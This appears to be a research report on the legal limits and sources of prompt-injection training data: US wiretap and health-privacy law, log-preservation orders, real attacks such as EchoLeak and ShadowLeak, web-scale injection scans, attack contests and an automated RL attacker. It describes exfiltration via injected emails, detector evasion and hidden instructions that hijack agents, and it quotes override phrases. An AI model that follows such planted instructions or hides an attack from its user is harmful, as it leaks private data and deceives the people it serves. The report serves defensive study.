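The leading case for the extension test is *Graham v. Noom* (2021). The software company FullStory recorded visitors' keystrokes and clicks on Noom's website. Nobody alleged that FullStory used the recordings itself, so the court treated the company as a tool that Noom used, like a tape recorder.

Other courts have since adopted the capability test. In Taylor's case, a woman phoned Domino's and gave her credit card number to a voice agent run by ConverseNow. The court applied the test in August 2025, though the complaint also alleged actual use. It quoted a claim on ConverseNow's website that with millions of conversations a month "our self-learning system evolves even faster every day". *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that a federal court in San Diego also adopted the test in November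 2025, in *Valencia v. Invoca*.

Federal wiretap law is less strict with vendors. It generally requires only one party's consent, and it exempts communications providers that intercept messages in the ordinary course of business. Farley and Saladrigas describe a January 2026 ruling from Illinois, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in which a judge dismissed a claim against the phone company RingCentral because transcribing and analyzing calls was essential to the service it sold. A vendor could defend scanning for injections on the same ground. It would be harder to argue that training a detector for other customers is essential to serving the customer whose traffic is used, and the judge distinguished the case from ones in which companies had used intercepted content for targeted advertising.

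To have standing in federal court, plaintiffs must also show a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) contrasts Ambriz with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that routine website tracking caused no actual harm. Vendors can't rely on that holding in every court, because state courts can be less strict about standing.

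Some defenses to wiretap claims concern only telephones. A California federal judge ruled for Papa John's and its call-center company in a wiretap case, as the California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) reported in July. In *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), Loeb & Loeb advises defendants to check early whether their call centers used any landline or cellular equipment, but this is little help to a vendor whose agent reads email.

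### From phone calls to mailboxes

Section 631 is harder to apply to email than to phone calls. Its clause on reading covers "any message", but only while the message is in transit or being sent or received. An agent that sorts each message on arrival is therefore closer to the calls in Ambriz than one that searches a mailbox for mail that arrived days ago. The courts haven't settled exactly where the boundary between the two lies.

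*Thele v. Google* may help settle it. The plaintiffs object that Google let Gemini analyze Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. In July 2026 the court dismissed their complaint because they hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed, or explained how it had harmed them. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that they have since amended the complaint.

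People who never chose the product are the most likely to object. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, the plaintiff sued the maker of an AI notetaker that another person in her meeting was using. She had never used the app or agreed to its terms (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026, *The Wave Continues to Build*). The surgeon who wrote to the law firm is in a similar position. The attacker is unlikely to sue over his own email, but a vendor has to examine the mail of everyone else who wrote to the firm to find it.

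### The incentive to give up training rights

The clause that counted against Google resembles the permission clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms, which vendors regard as protective. Under Lin's reasoning, a plaintiff could cite either company's clause as evidence of capability, even on behalf of people whose messages the vendor never trained on.

The potential cost is large. California Penal Code section 637.2 lets a person claim $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more. A class action over 10,000 intercepted emails could therefore seek

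10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

without proof that anybody lost money. Against this, the vendor has to set the value of attacks from customers who might opt in. Few firms with confidential mail would, so a cautious lawyer might advise deleting the clause altogether.

That advice assumes that giving up the right in writing removes the capability. An earlier ruling in *Yockey v. Salesforce* suggests that giving up the right can help. The judge applied the capability test but found that the complaint hadn't shown Salesforce could do anything with the chats except pass them to its client. The plaintiffs then added details about how Salesforce trained AI models on the chats, and the judge let the claim proceed. But in *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services*, the court also relied on the lack of evidence that Amazon's product was *incapable* of other uses. A company that promises not to train on text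 but can still read it might not satisfy that judge. Encrypting the text with keys that only the customer controls would be a stronger answer.

A narrower clause that allows training only on confirmed injections and only for security might not solve the problem. The capability test has no stated exception for security, and the judge in Taylor's case counted product improvement as the vendor's own purpose. The vendor could argue that the detector serves the customer whose mail it reads, but for a shared detector that argument is no stronger here than under the GDPR.

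The same rulings discourage vendors from publicizing how they use customer traffic. Bleicher and Landis note that the plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* quoted the company's own privacy policy, which said it used conversations to improve its services. A vendor that advertises how each customer's attacks strengthen its defenses may give plaintiffs similar statements to quote. This does not prove that vendors have changed their terms because of *Ambriz*, and Google's latest motion relies on notice to callers instead.

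### Health records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patients' records held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. Suppose the law firm is in California and defends the hospital instead of suing it. The hospital is a "covered entity" and the firm is its "business associate", a company that handles identifiable health information on the hospital's behalf. A vendor whose agent reads that information for the firm is a business associate too. If the firm represented the patient, HIPAA generally wouldn't govern the firm's copy of the same email.

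Under 45 CFR 164.502(a)(3), a business associate may use health information only as its contract allows or the law requires. Scanning for injections is easy to justify, because HIPAA's security rule requires business associates to protect electronic records against reasonably anticipated threats.

The hospital's permission may not be enough, because under section 164.504(e) the contract generally can't authorize a use that would be unlawful for the hospital itself. The rule makes an exception for the business associate's "proper management and administration" but doesn't define the phrase. A vendor could argue that it includes securing its own systems. That argument is weaker for a detector the vendor supplies to unrelated customers, so training one on identifiable records would normally require each patient's written authorization.

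HIPAA does not restrict de-identified health records, so a vendor may train on them if no other law or contract forbids it. But the US Department of Health and Human Services treats removing identifiers as a use of the original records, so a vendor acting as a business associate may remove them only if its contract with the customer allows it.

Section 164.514 offers two ways to de-identify health records. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the vendor can remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, email addresses and most dates, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining text could still identify the patient. The second method works better for billing records than for a surgeon's letter, because an account of an unusual injury may identify the patient even with names removed, particularly if newspapers covered the accident.

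Keeping only the white text would satisfy either method easily, though the contract would still have to allow the vendor to make the cut.

### California's exception for security

California's consumer privacy regulations are much more permissive toward vendors than its wiretap law. They apply to "service providers", which process personal information for a business under a written contract. Section 7050 of the regulations lets a service provider use that information to prevent, detect or investigate security incidents, and to protect against malicious or illegal activity, even if the contract doesn't list those purposes.

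Service providers may also use the information internally to improve the service they provide, as long as they don't use it to perform services for somebody else. In one official example, a company that sends marketing emails may study how recipients respond and offer the improved service to all its customers, but it may not use one customer's mailing list for another. By analogy, a vendor could learn from attacks on one firm and offer all its customers a better detector, provided it didn't pass on the firm's correspondence.

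This goes further than European law, where a processor that trains a shared detector probably becomes a controller. But the regulations only fill gaps in a contract and don't override an explicit ban, such as Anthropic's ban on training with business content. They also don't cover health records governed by HIPAA, and many small law firms are too small for the statute to apply.

They also do not protect the vendor from a wiretap suit. If a vendor relied on section 7050 to train on an attack, the surgeon could cite that training as evidence that the vendor was reading his mail for its own purposes.

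### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Text that a vendor stores for security can also end up in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the customer. The New York Times and other news organizations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its logs to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked to delete.

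OpenAI's answers didn't satisfy Wang, and on May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that it would have to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

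Wang denied reconsideration on May 16. She was concerned that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats, which would make the surviving logs unrepresentative. At a hearing on May 27, she stressed that the order wasn't permanent and that the data wouldn't become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge on June 26, Bloomberg Law reported.

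The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention, according to an OpenAI FAQ quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also didn't cover traffic under zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of it to preserve. A law firm with an ordinary API account would have lost its 30-day deletion period even though it had no part in the dispute.

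OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). In an October update, the company said the Times was still demanding that OpenAI keep some user data from April to September.

On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and on December 2 she refused to reconsider, Bloomberg Law reported. Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang relied on: a sample of 20 million from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the parties could do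 with the logs.

The sample consisted of consumer chats, so a law firm can infer little from it about how a court would treat privileged business mail. But the orders show that a court could forbid a vendor to delete an archive of attacks on schedule and could let an opponent's lawyers examine part of it. Neither order gave OpenAI any new right to train on the logs.

A vendor can reduce this risk by storing only the injected text. If the data is stored in the customer's own account, most demands would probably go to the customer, although a court could still order a vendor to produce records it controls.

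### Which rules actually prevent training

The rules differ most in whose agreement could make the training lawful.

| Rule | Effect on training a shared detector | Who could permit it |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, identifiable records | Generally blocks it, even if the hospital agrees | Each patient, in writing |
| HIPAA, de-identified text | Requires permission to remove the identifiers | The customer, by contract |
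| California wiretap law | Requires consent where the law applies; makes it costly even to reserve the right | Everyone in the conversation |
| California privacy regulations | Allow some security uses unless the contract forbids them | No further permission needed |
| Preservation and disclosure orders | Don't restrict training, but raise the cost of storage | Not applicable |

A vendor can get a hospital's permission to de-identify records when it signs the contract, but it has no comparable opportunity to ask the hospital's patients or the strangers who write to the hospital's lawyers.

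## Where real injections have been found: EchoLeak and scans of the public web

Contracts and privacy law deprive vendors of useful training data only if customers' mail contains attacks that vendors can't find elsewhere. There is little evidence on whether it does. Security researchers developed EchoLeak, the best-documented attack on business email, and it has no known victims. The largest published collection of real injections comes from public web pages, which anybody can search.

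### What one email could do to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organization's email, files and chats and giving the most relevant results to a language model. Until May 2025, an outsider could steal some of this data by sending an employee a single email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something the email seemed to cover, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions to put sensitive information into a web address. The employee's browser then automatically requested that address, which sent the information to the attacker.

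*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to click anything. The attacker could have taken whatever was in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had retrieved.

Ravia's team at Aim Security, an AI security company, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, Information Security Buzz reported. The flaw became public in June under the catalog number CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft classified it as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave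 it 7.5.

Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that Microsoft reported no *known* exploitation. A company may know of no attacks because it searched thoroughly and found none, or because it had little data to search. Neither Ravia nor Aim Security explains how Microsoft checked.

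Microsoft had injection detectors in front of Copilot, but the researchers got past them by writing the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia considers such an email hard, though not impossible, to detect. He says that good collections of real-world injections are scarce, and that a detector needs a lot of training data because attacks can vary so much in topic, tone and language. Aim sells a rival defense, but vendors make the same point about scarcity when they argue for learning from deployment.

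A detector would need hard negatives as well as attacks in its training data to catch such emails without flagging ordinary workplace requests. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attack also got around Copilot's removal of unsafe links and misused a Microsoft web domain that Copilot's page trusted. These other steps didn't depend on the detector, and a company can repair flaws like these without training a model.

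### Which records would have revealed a real attack

If a criminal had found the flaw first and used it on the law firm, the lawyer would probably have noticed nothing, because the email could also contain an instruction for Copilot not to cite it as a source. The detector would not have raised an alarm. The firm's network logs might not have revealed the attack either, because the browser contacted a Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker's server. A log that recorded only destinations would have shown a routine connection from an employee's computer to Microsoft.

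Microsoft hosted the mail, made the agent and carried the stolen data. It was therefore the only company that could have matched the email to Copilot's answer and the outgoing request, if it had kept the records and had permission to examine them.

About four months passed between Aim's report and the fix, and the flaw may have existed for longer. A vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days could check only the most recent month for earlier attacks. But the planted email stays in the mailbox until somebody deletes it. Once researchers have explained what to look for, the customer can search old mail, which can go back further than the agent's logs, without sending anything to the vendor.

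ShadowLeak, disclosed in September 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find personal data in the inbox and visit the attacker's web address with the data attached. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, according to Addison's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026).

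In ShadowLeak, the agent used OpenAI's servers to visit the address, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the employer's computers.

| Record | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Planted email | Customer and Microsoft | Customer and Google |
| What the agent read and did | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Outgoing request | Customer's browser and Microsoft's servers | OpenAI's servers |

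Google could have found the email but not the theft. OpenAI processed both, but its rules for Google data normally exclude connector content, including this email, from training. The customer could have supplied the email and explained what the user wanted, but would first have needed a reason to suspect an attack.

### What researchers found on public web pages

Web pages are much easier to study. Most of the public research relies on Common Crawl, a free archive that adds billions of pages a month. A vendor doesn't need a customer's permission to scan, store, read or train on these pages, although copyright and data protection law may still apply.

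Khodayari and Acharya searched about half of the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan for internet-connected computers. Tutorials and news articles also quote these phrases, so the researchers checked the 31,206 matches using grouping and manual review. About half were real injections.

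Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched several monthly archives for known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each suspicious passage, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often educational material about prompt injection.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) drew on security telemetry from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. The pages it describes are public, though the company's products may have helped find them. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* is a smaller collection from live websites.

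| Study | Where it looked | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and Acharya | 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages each | No total; 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 |
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | 12 published cases and 22 techniques; no total |
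| Forcepoint | Live public websites | 10 verified injections |

Few of these injections resemble the attack on the law firm. In Khodayari and Acharya's collection, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. The most common template was a request for random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13, about one in 1,200, were meant to steal data, and 9 of those were just requests for the system's hidden instructions.

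Website operators wrote about 80% of the Common Crawl injections themselves, often to keep scrapers away. Some contain instructions such as "Do not train on this content", which makes them awkward to train on.

Google also found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few crude attempts at theft. It did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, even though researchers had published working data-theft prompts in 2025. The 32% increase it reported is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint studies and noted that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that templates shared across websites suggested organized tools.

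Unit 42 reported more serious aims than Khodayari and Acharya did. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the aims in Unit 42's telemetry, while command injection, the closest category in Khodayari and Acharya's study, made up about 1%. The two studies define their categories differently, and a security company's telemetry may contain more malicious sites than a general web archive.

In Unit 42's most elaborate case, a scam page selling "military glasses" contained hidden instructions telling an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on the page, hidden by many different methods, which the attackers had labeled in the page's code. It knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like this had fooled such a system in actual use.

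Khodayari and Acharya tested their injections by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of them. Small models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Commercial models did so in only 5 of 800 trials. The models had no tools, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would have done. It does suggest that a current commercial model would learn very little from most of these injections.

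### What Microsoft found in private email

Microsoft's Defender products scan business email, so Microsoft can look for injections in places that Common Crawl can't reach. It has published results from two such searches, and neither found anything like EchoLeak.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies put links in emails and on web pages that users can click to open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of AI-related links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, all promotional, from 31 companies. Unlike ordinary indirect injections, these prompts reach the assistant as the user's own message.

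The other search looked for invisible characters, which attackers can use to write instructions that a language model can read but a person can't see. Microsoft (2026) reported in September that the first version of this search kept flagging the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

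On February 9, the daily count jumped from about 21,000 messages to more than 1.3 million. Microsoft examined a sample and found advertisements for fake business loans, with no instructions to an AI. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" to get past spam filters. If a vendor had trained its detector on every match as a confirmed attack, the detector would have learned to recognize loan spam.

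These results weaken the idea that private mail is full of sophisticated injections, but they don't refute it, because each search looked for only one technique. Both searches could have missed the EchoLeak email, since it needed neither a link to an AI assistant nor invisible text.

Other evidence from email security companies is suggestive but imprecise. Addison, who works for Darktrace, wrote in May 2026 that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims. She also reported a 90% increase in customer deployments with signs of possible injection since Darktrace began monitoring in late 2025. But she gave no starting figure, so the increase could be from 10 deployments to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. Darktrace also couldn't always confirm that a suspicious email was an attack. Phishing emails reported by Barracuda, which were aimed at both people and AI assistants, show that criminals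 try this, but not how often.

Microsoft may soon know more, because in July it began rolling out a scan for prompt injection in incoming email for organizations on certain plans. According to a Microsoft notice to administrators, the system automatically quarantines high-confidence threats before an AI system can process them. A quarantined email has its full text and a provisional label, but no record of a user's task or an agent's action, because no agent has read it. It is therefore more useful for training a detector than for training the agent's model.

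### Whether private attacks are more valuable

Private attacks are probably more valuable because a mailbox contains things worth stealing, and an attacker who writes to one firm leaves no copy on the public web. Khodayari and Acharya acknowledge that their archive may underrepresent pages behind logins and misses pages that show an injection only to AI agents.

However, comparing EchoLeak with the web scans doesn't establish this, because it compares the best work of professional researchers with the everyday efforts of website owners and pranksters. EchoLeak shows what an expert could do to a mailbox, but it isn't a sample of what criminals send.

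The search methods may also make public attacks look cruder than they are. Khodayari and Acharya, Google and Forcepoint all started by searching for familiar injection phrases. An injection that reads like an ordinary instruction to a colleague contains none of them, so these studies would probably have missed EchoLeak's text even on a public page. Public attacks may seem different from private ones partly because these searches find the attacks that are easy to recognize.

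Khodayari and Acharya's 15,387 injections reduce to 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of the injections, so the collection is much less varied than its size suggests. EchoLeak was a single disclosure, but it revealed a kind of injection that a detector Microsoft had already deployed could miss.

Researchers' disclosures are also easy to use, because the researchers know which text is the attack, what the user asked and what the agent did, and they can run the whole test in an account with invented data. They can't supply a firm's real correspondence or show how common an attack is. Their discoveries may also overlap. Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products, so a vendor that had studied those would have found much of it familiar.

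Disclosures also arrive late. EchoLeak was kept private for about five months while Microsoft prepared and released its fix, so other vendors couldn't learn from it during that time. If a criminal had discovered the same flaw, customer traffic might have contained the only examples of the attack. But Microsoft's detector would have missed them, so finding them would still have required another method.

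## Attack data vendors can use: competitions, automated attackers and consumer browsers

Vendors can get attack data without waiting for criminals to attack their customers. They can pay people to attack a test system, train a model to write injections, or assemble examples from public text. None of this involves a customer's correspondence, so the contracts, retention agreements and privacy laws that protect the law firm's mailbox hardly restrict it. Companies that make AI browsers can also use the pages their agents read for ordinary users. That is still customer traffic, but consumer terms usually protect it less.

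### Public competitions

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest led by Microsoft researchers that closely resembles the law firm's situation. Contestants wrote an email for a simulated mailbox. A simulated user then asked an assistant to summarize recent messages or answer a question about them. The contestant won if the assistant sent an email the user hadn't requested. At the hardest level, the assistant also had to find a profit forecast in another message and send it out.

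The contestant's email usually also had to get past a defense, such as Microsoft's commercial injection detector or a language model prompted to look for attacks. Contestants knew how the defenses worked and learned which steps of each attempt had succeeded, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies. In one winning email, "Nate" asks a colleague to send an overdue confirmation and offers pizza and beer as thanks.

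Evading the detectors seems to have made the attacks weaker. In the first phase, about 19% of the emails that a defense caught would have made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of those that got through.

The security firm Gray Swan runs a broader contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a round with 41 scenarios involving office assistants, coding agents and agents that operate a screen. In one scenario, a fake marketing email contains instructions for an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Contestants generally also had to ensure that the agent's final reply gave the user no hint of the attack. The law firm's agent likewise gives no hint when it sends the file and then writes a competent summary.

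| | LLMail-Inject | Gray Swan round |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2024 to April 2025, in two phases | Late 2025 |
| Participants | 839 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | 271,588 |
| Full success | Under 1% of first-phase attempts | 3.2% of attempts; 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model |
| Setting | One email assistant with invented mail | 41 scenarios, some based on real code and transcripts |
| Who gets the attacks | Everyone | Each lab gets those on its own and open-weight models; UK and US government institutes get all; the public gets 95 |

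Gray Swan's contestants had more information than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew which tool call they had to trigger. An outsider who emails the law firm has to guess what the lawyer will ask her agent to do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The extra information mostly helps with training because it produces stronger attacks.

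Contest data is also easy to label. About 29,000 of the distinct emails in LLMail-Inject triggered the tool, which proves they work as attacks, and Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend them for training detectors. The contestants knew the organizers would publish their submissions, and the other emails in the mailbox were invented, so a vendor can store, read and train on all of the data.

New contests keep adding to the supply of attack data. An earlier Gray Swan competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), contributed its submissions to public benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds of the injection contest between early 2026 and August. It also announces a three-week competition with large prizes for injections against the software that commercial agents run in. Several AI labs are sponsoring that competition, partly to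 improve their future models and safeguards.

### Training a model to write injections

Contests need prize money and weeks of people's time. An automated attacker can run whenever the vendor has spare computing power. OpenAI describes how it trained one with reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser:

1. The attacker, itself a language model, looks for an injection that will make the agent do something harmful, such as send an email or make a bank transfer.
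2. It writes a candidate and submits it to a simulator.
3. The simulator runs the agent as if it had come across the injection during a user's task, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the test several times before committing to a final version.
5. Training rewards successful attacks, which makes the attacker more likely to use similar strategies again.

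OpenAI doesn't give the exact reward. It says reinforcement learning suits the problem because a harmful task can take the agent tens or hundreds of steps, and it may not be clear until the end whether the attack worked.

This process produced the planted email that made the agent send the user's resignation. OpenAI then trained the agent to ignore the attacker's best injections and finish the user's task, giving priority to injections that still worked. In December 2025, it released a version trained this way to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. OpenAI's account doesn't include attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to tell how much the training helped.

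The simulation provides all five parts of a useful training record, including a label that is certain. The attacker can also read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's own tests with human attackers or in outside reports. Vendors can therefore also find unfamiliar attacks outside customer traffic.

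A vendor can also generate new attacks from a description of old ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort successful contest emails into 12 families of technique, such as faked authority and forged summaries. The model then wrote 500 new injections from these families, without feedback from the target models. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against the stronger GPT-5.2. That second rate is low, but each attempt takes little effort, and a vendor could discard the failures. This supports the idea that a vendor can learn from an attack on a customer by recording the technique and discarding the email.

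### Building examples from public text

Some researchers train detectors without any real attacks. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built their training set from two public sources, Wikipedia and Alpaca. Alpaca is a collection of language-model instructions, many of which come with a short text to work on.

| Label | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5,000 | Alpaca texts without their instructions |
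| Clean | 5,000 | Wikipedia passages of 100 to 10,000 words |
| Contaminated | 2,500 | An Alpaca text followed by an unrelated Alpaca instruction and its text |
| Contaminated | 2,500 | An Alpaca instruction alone |
| Contaminated | 5,000 | A Wikipedia passage with an Alpaca instruction at a random point |

The researchers ran each example through an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded the numbers it had computed internally when it reached the end of the text. They then trained a simple classifier on those numbers to separate clean from contaminated examples. In tests on public benchmarks, the classifier raised a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless texts and missed 1.4% of attacks.

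Anyone can follow this recipe without a customer's permission. But none of the clean examples contains an instruction, so the classifier learns to detect whether a text contains one. That works for an encyclopedia article, but the law firm's mail is full of legitimate instructions. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions may cause false alarms. Their harmless test texts came mostly from question-answering and other standard language tasks, so the 0.5% false-alarm rate may not apply to business mail. Even at that rate, the service in the earlier example would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day from the 10 million tool outputs it screens.

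The contaminated examples also differ from real attacks. The planted instruction is typically an ordinary request, such as "Summarize the given passage," inserted into unrelated text. An attacker targeting the law firm can write an instruction that fits an expert witness's email. The examples also omit the user's task, which often determines whether a request to send a file is an attack.

### Live pages from Perplexity's browser agent

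Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, has begun training detectors on attacks from live traffic. Its first BrowseSafe study used customer traffic for realistic page structures, but the attacks were artificial and the "data flywheel" was only a proposal. *BrowseSafe++*, a much larger successor published by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, took most of its injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

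Perplexity can collect such pages because its servers host the browser's chat and agent sessions. The security firm Trail of Bits described this setup in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) and found that cookies and browsing data stay on the user's computer.

Turning those pages into training data took several steps:

| Step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Collect about 603,000 pages flagged by a classifier, plus a daily sample containing suspicious phrases | 1,152,315 |
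| Remove duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Keep pages that AI models judge to contain an injection | 58,036 |
| Replace private details with invented ones | 48,092 |
| Make a clean copy of each page and check both versions | 32,187 |

Software first masked personal details. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection, and a page needed four of the six votes to stay. Another model rewrote the surrounding text but left the injection unchanged, and people checked about a tenth of the rewritten pages. The clean copies serve as the "clean twins" the detector needs to avoid false alarms. After adding artificial attacks from the first study, the researchers used 29,500 pairs for training and the rest for testing.

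Only 5.3% of the candidate pages contained an injection, so Perplexity had to process about 18 harmless pages for each attack. It also apparently still had pages from autumn 2025 about a year later, since one of the models that voted, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has a model card dated September 2026. A vendor that deletes its traffic after 30 days couldn't build such a collection retrospectively.

The phrase "deployed browser agent" could refer to a product for consumers, businesses or both. If business customers used the agent, their contracts would determine whether Perplexity could train on the pages the agent read for them. Consumer traffic raises legal questions too, because a user's webmail contains messages from people who never agreed to Perplexity's terms.

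Other browser vendors have been less specific. OpenAI wrote only that it "can" use techniques from real attackers in Atlas's training, and Anthropic hasn't reported what its Chrome pilot contributed.

Users also publish attacks. Fortune (2025) reported that several people posted working injections against Atlas around its launch, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons. OpenAI's security chief said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. A company can block a campaign without training on the pages involved.

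### What these sources leave out

Defenses trained on data from competitions, automated attackers and consumer browsers could miss the attacks that matter most to businesses. A contest organizer chooses the attacker's goal, an automated attacker can explore only what its designers simulate, and consumers don't open the internal systems that a bank's employees use.

The choice of goal is probably the smallest of these problems. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a model to reword successful contest emails for other goals, then tested them on GPT-4o, an older model. The reworded emails made it upload a file to an attacker 28% of the time and delete calendar entries 45%. The original emails also worked 37% of the time on a simple coding agent, compared with 58% in the setting they were written for.

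A vendor can also extend a simulation. If law firms keep their files in a system that the simulator lacks, the vendor could build an imitation from the product's manual and fill it with invented cases. An automated attacker could then explore the system's tools, but the invented cases might not resemble what lawyers write.

Consumer browsing overlaps with office work. Of the 32,187 live injections in *BrowseSafe++*, 11,713 were on news sites and blogs, 5,342 in shared documents and 651 in email. Email accounts for only 2% of the live collection, but those 651 examples are useful because vendors have published little else about attacks in real mailboxes.

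The collection probably underrepresents targeted attacks, though, for two reasons. First, Perplexity's initial filter could find only pages that its classifier flagged or that contained known phrases. In the finished collection, which includes the older artificial attacks, Zhang and colleagues classify 96% of injections as explicit commands and only 1% as "stealth" attacks that blend into ordinary text. Second, the last round of checks discarded any injection that contained a third party's private information. An injection asking for "the client's file" could pass, but one that named the client would not.

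More pages of the same kind may also add less over time. Zhang and colleagues sort injections by technique, position on the page and goal, and emphasize that new combinations keep appearing. But the share of distinct injections with a new combination fell from about 2% (279 of 13,500) in the last quarter of 2025 to about 0.5% (19 of 3,761) in the third quarter of 2026. These categories are broad, so two attacks in the same category can still differ a great deal.

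The larger gap in these sources is in harmless text. A contest with invented emails can produce thousands of attacks on a mailbox, but it can't show how often lawyers tell each other to forward, delete or ignore something. Perplexity's clean pages contain real buttons, menus and help text, which are useful hard negatives for a browser agent but a poor substitute for a bank's internal mail.

### Whether the defenses hold against new attackers

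Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained on simulated web content, is good evidence that a vendor can make substantial progress on defenses without business traffic. It was the most robust of 13 models in Gray Swan's contest, with only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeding. Contestants still found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results. For every model, successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

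When Dziemian and colleagues tried the few attacks that beat Opus 4.5 on the other models, they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. The team also tried a selection of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, and none worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor may therefore learn more from a few attacks that beat a strong model than from thousands that beat a weak one. Labs that take part in these contests receive the attacks that beat their own models.

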